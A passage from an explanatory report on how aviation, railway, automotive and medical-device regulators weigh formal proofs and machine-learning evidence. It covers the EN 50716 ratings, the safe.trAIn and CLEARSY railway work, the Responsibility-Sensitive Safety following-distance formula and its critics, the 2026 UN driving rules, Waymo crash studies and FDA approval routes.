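If a table is wrong, the check proves only that the system reproduces the error. Suppose the table recommends a left turn where only a right turn is safe. If the network recommended the right turn, the researchers' procedure would count this as a mistake and add the left turn to the exceptions. The tables come from an optimization based on a mathematical model of how aircraft move, so they need separate evidence, such as simulated encounters and flight tests. Proofs like those of Katz and colleagues can also help, because they check the advice against a separately stated safety property instead of the table.

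The guarantee depends on rounding for inputs that fall between grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft. If they are evenly spaced over the full circle, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that shifts the other aircraft's calculated position sideways by almost 800 feet.

The original systems avoid such jumps by interpolating between the table's scores for each piece of advice. Suppose a left turn scores 6 at 0 degrees and 0 at 9 degrees, while a right turn scores 5 at both. At 3 degrees, interpolation gives the left turn a score of 4, so the original system would choose right. The Safety Net would round 3 degrees to 0 and choose left. The two systems can therefore disagree in flight even though they agree at every grid point.

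Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and leave guarantees for the continuous space to future work. They describe an earlier Safety Net study that used verifiers to check whole regions between grid values instead of single points, but only for one value of the time to closest approach and with both aircraft at fixed speeds.

An authority could ask the developer to repeat the check on the aircraft's own computer, where rounding errors might change the advice. At the speeds in the table, checking all 38.6 million points would take about half an hour on a workstation. It would take longer on a slower onboard computer but should still be feasible.

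A regulator could also ask whether the network is necessary. For HCAS and VCAS, a plain list with one byte of advice for each grid point would give the same advice without a neural network. It would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets. Christensen and colleagues instead compare their systems with the full table for ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. That table needs at least 4 GiB, but it covers a much larger problem. They estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but a plain list that stores two pieces of advice per byte would need only 17 MiB. A network might save more space in the full ACAS Xu, which would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each network, but developers have yet to show how long its list of exceptions would be.

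## How do railway approval bodies treat machine learning?

Conventional railway signaling suits mathematical proof. Its central rules are easy to state (two trains must never occupy the same section of track, for example), and a train can usually stop if something goes wrong. Engineers proved signaling software correct decades ago, and the European software standard counts such proofs as evidence. The same standard advises against machine learning in any function that has a safety integrity level.

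### Proof and machine learning in EN 50716

Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which runs without drivers, opened in 1998. Engineers at Matra Transport had developed the safety-critical parts of its train control software with the B Method, which refines an abstract specification into a program in steps, each of which requires a proof. Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999) report in *Météor* that this took about 27,800 proofs and produced 86,000 lines of code, in which later tests found no errors.

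The current standard for such software is EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), from the European committee for electrotechnical standards. It rates development techniques for SIL 1 to 4 and for a lower level called Basic Integrity:

| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1–2 | SIL 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods for modeling | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
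| Formal proof of software components | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Running and testing components | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

At SIL 3 and 4, the standard approves two combinations of techniques for checking a component. If the developer uses either one, the assessor must accept the choice and may check only that the developer applied it correctly. Both combinations include testing and a measure of how much code the tests cover. One adds a formal proof, and the other adds static analysis, which examines the code without running it. A proof can therefore replace static analysis but not testing. Aviation practice is more permissive, since Airbus uses proofs in place of some unit tests.

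A developer may still use machine learning at SIL 1 or above, where it is "not recommended", but must record the reasons, which the assessor may accept. CENELEC lists four problems that it does not yet trust any technique to solve. Training data may leave out situations that occur in practice, nobody can tell how much of the trained software a test covers, the network may have learned the wrong function, and small changes to an image can change the output.

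The standard also states that nobody can analyze the structure of trained software, so static analysis cannot supplement testing. That claim is too broad, because verification tools have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks from their weights. Such tools can help check a network and its sensitivity to small changes, but they do not help with gaps in the training data or a wrongly learned function.

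A draft amendment would not change these ratings. *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes the amendment as adding guidance to clear up misunderstandings about AI. The guidance will state that the table with the "not recommended" rating mainly concerns the design of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools, the programs developers use to write and check software. It will also give examples of AI in areas that are not critical to safety. According to the notice, standards for verifying AI in railways are still at an early stage, and guidance without new requirements leaves developers free to experiment.

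In line with the ratings, railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* by Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who work for the train manufacturer Alstom. They blame strict standards and regulations. They also note that the target accuracy for AI models is typically 80–99%, while a SIL 4 function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the hazard rate also depends on how often the system faces a dangerous situation. If an obstacle appears once in 5,000 hours and the system misses 1% of obstacles, it misses two per million hours, which would be within the range for SIL 1.

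### Three ways to show acceptable risk

EN 50716 covers software, but a railway also has to show that the risk of the whole change is acceptable. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out how. The company proposing the change first judges whether it is significant, considering among other things how novel and complex it is and what the worst credible failure would be. For a significant change, the company must analyze the hazards and have an independent assessment body examine the work. It can justify each risk in one or more of three ways:

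- **Code of practice:** the company follows written rules that control the hazard when someone applies them correctly.
- **Reference system:** it compares the new system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in use.
- **Explicit risk estimation:** it estimates how often the hazard will cause harm and how severe the harm will be.

A proof can count as evidence within one of these three routes, for instance when a code of practice recommends it, but it is not a separate route.

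Machine learning can rule out the easiest ways of showing that a railway system is safe. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes a Deutsche Bahn project in which a robot photographs the underside of trains and software is meant to look for damage such as torn cables. The company and a research institute searched rulebooks from rail, aviation, medicine and the car industry, but found none that covered the safety of such a system from start to finish. They also knew of no comparable system, since existing ones assist human inspectors rather than replace them. The project therefore turned to explicit risk estimation.

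Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, reach similar conclusions about detecting obstacles on the track. No code of practice exists, and driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run in protected surroundings. They report that safe.trAIn, a German research project, considers it appropriate for a system to fail on 1% of the occasions when it is needed. In principle, a developer could test this without a formal proof, since about 300 independent encounters with obstacles and no failures would support the figure with 95% confidence. It is difficult, however, to find 300 encounters that represent real operation.

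### The driver as a reference system

If no existing machine is comparable, the obvious reference is the person the new machine would replace. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that the regulation allows this. They work at a research center within Germany's Federal Railway Authority but do not speak for it officially. A reference system must have a record of acceptable safety, similar functions and interfaces, and similar operating and environmental conditions. A camera system needs to match only the driver's relevant functions, since "similar" does not mean identical, and experts generally accept that an ordinary color camera is similar to the eye. The regulation excludes human operators from its definition of a "technical system", but it does not require the reference system to be a technical system.

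The comparison needs measurements of drivers, and few are public. Tagiew and Balaji describe a new dataset of 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h and sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, 90 or 180 cm wide, which appeared about 800 m ahead. The researchers recorded each driver's reaction time and distance from the cube.

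These data can help set a target for a machine's reaction time, but they do not show how often drivers miss an obstacle, because the published records leave out the missed cubes. The drivers also knew that cubes would appear and saw several on most runs, whereas a driver in ordinary service may go months without meeting an obstacle and is probably less alert. All the cubes stood on straight track.

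A train driver may see an obstacle too late to stop. In German field tests that Tagiew and Balaji cite, drivers typically noticed a person at 240 m by day and at less than 60 m by night. A train that slows by 1 m/s every second needs about 390 m to stop from 100 km/h.

Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, estimated how many collisions drivers do avoid. Railways record collisions but rarely near misses, so nobody knows how often obstacles appear. The researchers therefore assumed that drivers can never stop in time at night or in curves. Every obstacle then causes a recorded accident in those conditions, and the accident rate there equals the obstacle rate. Straight track in daylight accounted for 41.55% of train running but only 33.72% of the 611 accidents they could use. If obstacles are equally common everywhere, the share that drivers avoid in good visibility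 is

1 − (33.72/41.55) / (66.28/58.45) ≈ 28%.

The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 16% to 40%. Drivers are assumed to avoid nothing in the other conditions, so the overall figure is 28% of 41.55%, or about 12%.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. If drivers avoided just 10% of collisions at night and in curves, the same data would give 36% in good visibility and 21% overall. The researchers also counted track as curved if its radius was below 10 km. Track with a 10 km radius bends by only about 3 m over the 240 m at which drivers typically notice a person, so many of these curves may not block the driver's view. There could also be an error in the other direction, because the accidents include collisions with wild animals. If animals are on the track more often at night, the method counts obstacles that were never there by day as ones that drivers avoided.

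A low estimate of human performance makes it easier for a driverless train to pass. Four of the six researchers work for Futurail, a company that develops such trains, so an authority should want someone else to repeat the estimate. The target also depends on the choice of measure. Thomas and Conrad note that a common assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours would lead to much stricter targets. Testing drivers and machines on the same obstacles, at the same distances and speeds and in the same light, would be fairer than comparing a machine's detection rate with the share of collisions that drivers avoid.

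### The safe.trAIn safety case

safe.trAIn went further than setting a target and built a trial safety case for a driverless regional train that detects obstacles with machine learning. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, who work for Siemens, explain the method. The project started from a list of 22 ways in which AI can undermine safety, such as wrong labels in the training data or a lack of robustness. Engineers broke each relevant concern down into goals for this particular train. For robustness, the goals might cover fog and heavy rain. They then set requirements that someone could check, with a numerical threshold where possible, and assigned each one to a stage of development that would produce the evidence.

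The thresholds are the weak point of this method. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that it may be impossible to determine how a concern affects the safety of the whole train, so experts have to judge what is good enough. They also warn that such lists of concerns may be incomplete.

The project found suitable methods for many of the concerns, but could not show that it had resolved four:

| Concern | What was missing |
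|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Evidence that results from artificial images carry over to real ones |
| Corner cases | A way to find the rare, difficult situations, and a reliable alarm for scenes unlike the training data |
| Uncertainty | The project did not address how to limit the network's uncertainty or monitor it in operation |
| Data drift | Methods exist for noticing that conditions have changed, but the project had not applied them to this train |

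Better proofs of robustness would hardly shorten this list, because they cover only pictures that someone has supplied, and those don't include corner cases nobody has thought of. The problem with synthetic data also affects the 1% target, because developers who can't collect enough real encounters have to simulate them.

### A network that proposes and a controller that checks

Another approach is to stop relying on the network for safety. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) presents such a design, which CLEARSY, a French company that specializes in safety-critical systems, tested for the International Union of Railways (UIC). A neural network uses the image from a front camera to propose the path of the track ahead. A separate controller without machine learning checks the proposal against the image from a second camera. It tries to detect a rail along each side of the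 path and checks that the two lines are parallel, 1,435 mm apart, and no more curved or steep than real track. If the path passes these checks, the controller calculates how far ahead the track is clear. Otherwise it reports a distance of zero.

CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) states that safety relies solely on the controller, so the network can be quite poor. CLEARSY trained its network on 650 images from a train simulation game, and it reached an accuracy of about 90%. The controller is conventional software, so its developer could prove it correct and earn the credit that EN 50716 gives for proof. From SIL 1 upward, the standard recommends a similar arrangement called a "safety bag", in which a monitor on an independent computer makes sure the main computer's actions are safe, though not necessarily correct. A developer might then argue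 that the network needs only Basic Integrity, a level at which the standard does not advise against machine learning.

The safety property is that the reported distance never exceeds the distance that is actually free. Henon divides it into claims about the geometry, the code and the hardware, and a further claim that any path the controller accepts is really free. This last claim rests on an assumption that only free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart. No proof about the code can establish that, so it has to be tested against the hazards a train meets:

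| Situation | Likely result under the controller's rules |
|---|---|
| The network draws a path across a field | The controller finds no rails and rejects it |
| A car or fallen tree covers a rail | The controller does not accept the path beyond it |
| One camera has shifted | The path does not match the second image, so the controller rejects it |
| Snow hides the rails | The controller reports no free track, and the train stops unnecessarily |
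| The network picks the neighboring track | The gauge is correct, so the controller may accept it |
| A truck beside the track sticks out into the train's path | Both rails may be visible, so the controller may accept the path |
| A person stands between the rails | Both rails may be visible, so the controller may accept the path |

The person between the rails is the most serious case, and someone standing there can leave both rails visible to the camera. Suppose the camera is 3 m above the track and a person 1.7 m tall and 50 cm wide stands midway between the rails, 100 m ahead. The person hides a strip of ground that extends to about 231 m from the camera and widens from 50 cm to about 1.15 m. The rails are 1.435 m apart, so both remain visible along their whole length. The 90 cm cubes from the German simulator tests would also leave both rails visible if placed midway between them.

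CLEARSY's test was a proof of concept, and Henon expects a real system to combine several kinds of sensor. He also notes that the method works best for problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Locating the rails is such a problem, but determining whether the space between and beside them is empty may not be, at least with a camera. A laser scanner could check for anything that rises above the rails within the width of the train, without recognizing what it is. The developer would then have to decide how large an object must be for the train to brake, since braking for every plastic bag would make the service unusable.

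## How do car regulators treat formal safety models?

Unnecessary braking is more dangerous in a car than in a train because it may cause a rear-end crash on a highway. Developers of self-driving cars therefore want a rule that keeps the car safe while still letting it drive in ordinary traffic. The best-known attempt to prove such a rule safe is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They worked for Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology that Intel bought that year.

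### The following-distance theorem

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, insist on its right of way or ignore what it can't see, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The first rule leads to a formula for the smallest safe gap between two cars in the same lane:

d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B))

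- d is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car.
- vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond.
- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during that time.
- b is the braking that the rear car can always achieve.
- B is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

In the worst case, the front car brakes at B while the rear car is still speeding up. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's.

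Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², the safe gap is 15 + 0.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 m. If it brakes at only 3 m/s², the safe gap grows to about 125 m. The two-second rule would leave 60 m, which is enough only if the rear car brakes at about 4.9 m/s² or harder.

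A wrong value for b can cause a crash. If b is set to 4 m/s² and the software keeps an 83 m gap, but worn brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the car hits the stopped car ahead at about 57 km/h.

The proof that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead works like the one for repeated doses of vancomycin. The car may drive normally while the gap is larger than d. When the gap becomes too small, the car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. The formula guarantees enough room for this response, so the car either regains a safe gap or stops before hitting the car ahead. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the method to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views.

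### Causing a crash and being in one

With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim to guarantee that a car never causes a crash. They do not promise that it will never be in one, because a car with other vehicles on every side cannot avoid one that swerves into it. They count a road user as responsible for a crash only if it broke the RSS rules, so by definition a car that follows the rules cannot be to blame. Beyond this definition, the theorem shows that no collisions happen if everyone follows the rules. Mathematics cannot settle whether the rules match what people regard as careful driving.

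People can therefore be hurt without the car being to blame. The RSS paper gives the example of a pedestrian waiting at a crossing where her light is red. The car may assume she will stay there, so it doesn't have to slow down. If she steps out too late for it to stop, the car is not responsible. At 50 km/h, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 31 m to stop. If she steps out 20 m ahead, it hits her at about 34 km/h. The car may also assume that a person hidden behind a parked car will not suddenly run into the road.

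In some crashes, RSS leaves nobody clearly responsible. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the front car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The rear car may have no room to swerve and hit the stationary vehicle. It obeyed the rules, which allowed it to assume that the front car was also keeping a safe distance. The front car broke the rules but was not in the collision.

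Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as one interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. A court could still decide that a careful driver would have slowed down near the crossing.

The theorem also assumes that the car knows where other road users are and how fast they are moving. The RSS paper treats sensing errors statistically and sets a target of at most one death per billion hours of driving. It claims that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to support this target, whereas test driving alone would take billions of miles. The approach relies on at least two independent systems detecting each object. If each system missed a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours, both would miss one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But fog or an unfamiliar object could make both systems fail at once, and the combined failure rate would then be much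 higher.

### Criticisms and replies

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, criticize the formula for comparing only the positions where the two cars come to rest. If the rear car has better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping position is safely behind the front car's.

In the example above, suppose the front car brakes at only 3 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s². The formula then gives a safe gap of zero, but the rear car needs at least 1.65 m, because it gains 0.75 m on the front car before it responds and another 0.9 m before their speeds match. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, but the stated result omits this condition. Koopman and colleagues published a corrected formula. The missing distance is small, but the error shows why an authority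 should have even short proofs checked independently.

Choosing values for the formula is a more serious problem. Koopman and colleagues calculated gaps for two cars at 25 m/s under different braking conditions. The gaps ranged from 1.4 m, when the rear car has much better brakes, to 727 m, when the rear car is on ice and the front car is on a road with good grip. They also list events that break the formula's assumptions. A boulder may stop the front car faster than its brakes could, a puddle may weaken the rear car's brakes, or another vehicle may cut in too close.

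Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. The rear car can't determine how hard the front car can brake, and assuming a very high value makes it drive too defensively. If the rear car treated every vehicle ahead as stationary, the 83 m gap in the example would grow to 139 m. They therefore want regulators to set the values, which could differ for wet or icy roads.

Intel funded the work by Koopman and colleagues, and Weast worked there, so their proposal is the closest thing to a reply from the model's backers. They suggest dividing the operating domain into many small parts, such as flat dry highway or icy hills, and proving the rule safe within each. The car must then judge, in terms of probability, which part it is in. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should treat a child as likely to follow and slow down sharply. The proposal separates what developers can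 prove from what they must estimate, but a car that mistakes ice for dry road still has no guarantee of safety.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) raises a different objection, that RSS describes the movement of cars with equations but does not express its rules in formal logic, so it is impossible to derive what the rules imply. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers this for the following-distance rule. It expresses the rule in the language of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, and proves that no collisions occur. It also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and uses this code to check whether simulated cars behave as the model assumes. The work covers movement along a lane, not lane changes or junctions.

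### "Provable safety modulo assumptions"

Some supporters of formal guarantees accept these limits and suggest the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning that the proof holds if its stated assumptions are true. Under this approach, the argument that a car is safe combines proofs about its basic software, measured failure rates for its sensors, and a proof that a simple gate passes only the commands that RSS allows. A neural network could propose the commands for the gate to check, much as CLEARSY's network proposes a path that a conventional controller checks. Researchers could then measure progress by how far they shorten the list of assumptions.

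Critics doubt that the gate can work, because one strict enough for a proof may prevent the car from driving well, while a looser one may allow unsafe commands. Others argue that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a car can't reliably estimate its uncertainty about things it has never encountered. Cause is also harder to define than it appears in the equations. When a car slides on ice, the fault may lie with its software or with the city that did not salt the road.

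Supporters reply that they claim only that the car will not cause crashes, which is also what we expect of a careful human driver. That is fair as to blame, but a regulator also has to consider how many people are hurt. "Will not cause crashes" is more accurate than "provably safe", but it helps a regulator only if the developer supplies the full list of assumptions and evidence for each one.

### What the standards ask for

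None of the main standards or rules for automated driving accepts a formal driving model as sufficient evidence of safety:

| Standard or rule | Subject | Role of a formal model such as RSS |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | None for the driving rule, but a proof about the code can earn credit |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault | One input to the safety argument |
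| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | One input to the safety argument |
| IEEE 2846 | Assumptions about other road users | Guides the model's assumptions but gives no credit |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | One input to the safety case |
| UN rules of 2026 | Automated driving systems | One input to the safety case |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Authorization of self-driving vehicles | No stated role, but a possible input |
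| US federal safety standards | Vehicle equipment and crash protection | None |

ISO 26262 grades hazards from A to D using automotive safety integrity levels, the car industry's version of SILs. It recommends formal verification of software components at the two highest levels, C and D, whereas EN 50716 "highly recommends" formal proof at SIL 3 and 4. A manufacturer could use a proof to show that its program calculates the safe gap correctly. But as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, a car whose hardware and software work as designed can still crash if the design leads to bad driving decisions.

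ISO 21448 covers such failures. It sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. The aim is to find unknown dangers and reduce known ones. Koopman and colleagues argue that RSS, applied to small parts of the operating domain, can enlarge the set of situations known to be safe. RSS cannot show that the developer has found all the dangerous ones.

ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approach of these two standards to AI. A proof that a network tolerates small changes in an image could support the safety argument that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for. The RSS formula would add little to that part of the argument because it assumes that the network has detected the car ahead.

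IEEE 2846 is the closest of these standards to RSS, and Weast chaired the group that wrote it. It lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model should make about other road users, such as a limit on how hard the car ahead may brake. But it does not set values for them, so a manufacturer still has to choose and defend the numbers that determine whether the gap is 83 m or 125 m.

UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover without prescribing a design or method. A developer could use RSS to support the claim that the car keeps a safe distance. The safety case would also need evidence about the car's brakes and sensors, and a way to detect when an assumption fails in use.

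### The new UN rules

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a reprinted UN News report, describes the main requirements. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, and monitor and report how their vehicles perform in service. Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

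Manufacturers must present the evidence as a safety case and show that their test methods are credible, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports. They must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer could include an RSS proof in the safety case, but the proof would not replace any of these tests.

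UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep themselves in a highway lane, includes a formula for when another vehicle cuts in. The car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in m/s. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The 2026 rules mostly take a different approach. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach suits systems that work in many kinds of traffic, but it does not meet the request by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that regulators set the values in their formula.

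The global rules for self-driving cars consist of two legal texts. The first, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking (law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but The Straits Times reported January 2027 (*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

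### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles under which authorized self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not mention formal proof. A manufacturer could use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to explain how it defines careful driving for its car, but whether the car is as safe as a human driver also depends on how well it detects its surroundings and how well the RSS assumptions match conditions on British roads. In 2025 the government planned to have the full regulatory system in place in the second half of 2027.

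The US supported the UN rules, but its federal government does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover things like brakes and crash protection but not how well a computer makes driving decisions. The government therefore has no test of those decisions that it could waive for a manufacturer with a proof. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can investigate defects and seek recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving.

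### How robotaxis are judged in practice

These crash reports have become the main public evidence on robotaxis. The newest independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Companies must report even minor incidents, whereas the human figures include only crashes reported to the police. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of the incidents definitely or possibly met that test.

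Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. That implies about 64 Waymo crashes. With so few crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%, even if the researchers classified every incident correctly.

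The reduction also varied by city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), adds that Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, where it had driven few miles. It also notes that the cars did not use freeways and drove nearly half their miles without passengers, which reduces the number of people who could be hurt.

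Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favorable. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's claim of 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives Waymo's figure for the reduction. Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an insurers' association is also asking for data on the severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated driving differently.

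None of these figures depends on whether a car follows a formal model, but the IIHS study shows which crashes such a model addresses. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The following-distance theorem concerns only the first kind of crash. Crash statistics include both kinds, along with crashes caused by faulty sensors or by pedestrians who ignore a red light.

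But crash statistics describe past software in particular cities, and they take millions of miles of driving to collect. A proof about the following-distance rule can remain valid after a software update if the rule, the brakes and the other assumptions stay the same. The data recorders that the UN rules require could help check those assumptions. For the car in the example, an authority could ask how often vehicles ahead braked harder than 8 m/s², and how often the car failed to reach 4 m/s² when it needed to.

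## How do medical-device regulators weigh guarantees?

Medical-device regulators usually want measurements before a product goes on sale, whereas Waymo collected its crash statistics while its cars were carrying passengers. In the US, the amount of evidence the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device is already on the market.

### Three routes to the US market

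Most of the simplest devices, such as bandages, need no application. Other manufacturers use one of three routes:

| Route | Used for | What the manufacturer must show | What a proof could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Devices similar to one already on the market | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one | Evidence that a technical difference does not create a particular hazard |
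| De Novo classification | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | General rules, plus special ones for this kind of device, are enough to control the risk | Evidence that the software meets one of the special rules |
| Premarket approval | Devices with the highest risk | Scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Part of the safety evidence |

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, which gives manufacturers little reason to pay for a proof. If the older device used for comparison reached the market without one, the new device can too, and a manufacturer gains nothing in the review by making the new device safer than the older one. Premarket approval requires the most evidence, though it can also shield the manufacturer from some lawsuits.

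On every route, reviewers start with the intended use, which covers what the device is for, who will use it and on which patients. A network that marks suspicious spots for a radiologist needs less evidence than the same network making the diagnosis alone. The manufacturer must show how well the device performs in its intended use and describe its limits in the labeling.

The FDA's detailed recommendations for AI software are still a draft. The 67-page document covers a product's whole life, including its data, risks and user interface (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The FDA previously listed the final version as a second-tier priority but has moved it to the top tier for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

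The FDA also plans draft guidance on generative AI and published a discussion paper on the subject in August (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A proven limit on a device's output could count in its favor on the second criterion, because it caps the harm a wrong output can do.

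Proofs might be most useful when a manufacturer changes a device. A manufacturer can agree with the FDA in advance on a "predetermined change control plan", then update its AI software without a new application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

If the infusion pump's manufacturer wants to retrain the dosing network every year, its plan could require a verifier to prove the overdose ceiling again for each new version and a separate program to check the certificate. Each new version would also have to perform at least as well as the previous one on a fixed set of patient records. Repeating the proof would take little work because the specification would stay the same.

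### An authorization based on measured performance

In April 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR through the De Novo pathway. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. It was the first authorized device to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

The developer tested it on 900 people with diabetes, none of whom had a history of the disease, at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff photographed each patient's eyes, and the software either referred the patient to a specialist or advised another test in 12 months. Trained photographers then took more detailed images, which experts at a University of Wisconsin reading center graded. The FDA's summary of its decision gives these results:

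| Software's advice | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| See a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Test again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

"Disease" here means anything worse than mild retinopathy. The software referred 173 of the 198 patients with disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly did not refer 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 89.5%. Both exceeded the targets the developer had set beforehand, 85% and 82.5%. But with only 198 sick patients, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 82% to 92%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. The table leaves out 33 patients whose images the software could not grade.

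A robustness proof could not have replaced this trial, because a robust network could still miss the same 25 patients every time.

The FDA's decision on one eye test does not show how it would treat a proof about a dose, partly because an overdose is easier to define than a diseased retina. A manufacturer seeking credit for such a proof can look for a precedent in the decision summaries the FDA publishes.

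### How the FDA judges a mathematical model

The FDA's closest method for weighing a mathematical claim is its guidance on simulations. Manufacturers sometimes simulate a device instead of testing it physically, for example to find out whether it will crack under repeated loads. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (FDA, 2023) explains how to show that such a simulation deserves trust, and applies to models based on physics or known biological mechanisms. In a webinar on the guidance, FDA scientist Pathmanathan (2024) lists stand-alone machine-learning models as outside its scope. The guidance would therefore cover the equations that describe how a drug moves through the body, but not the network that chooses the dose.

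The method has nine steps, most of which would also suit a proof. The manufacturer first states the question the model will be used to answer, which must be about the real world. Pathmanathan gives "Is the device safe?" as an example of a question that is too broad. For the pump, a suitable question might be "Can the network order a dose that raises a patient's blood concentration above 40 mg per liter?"

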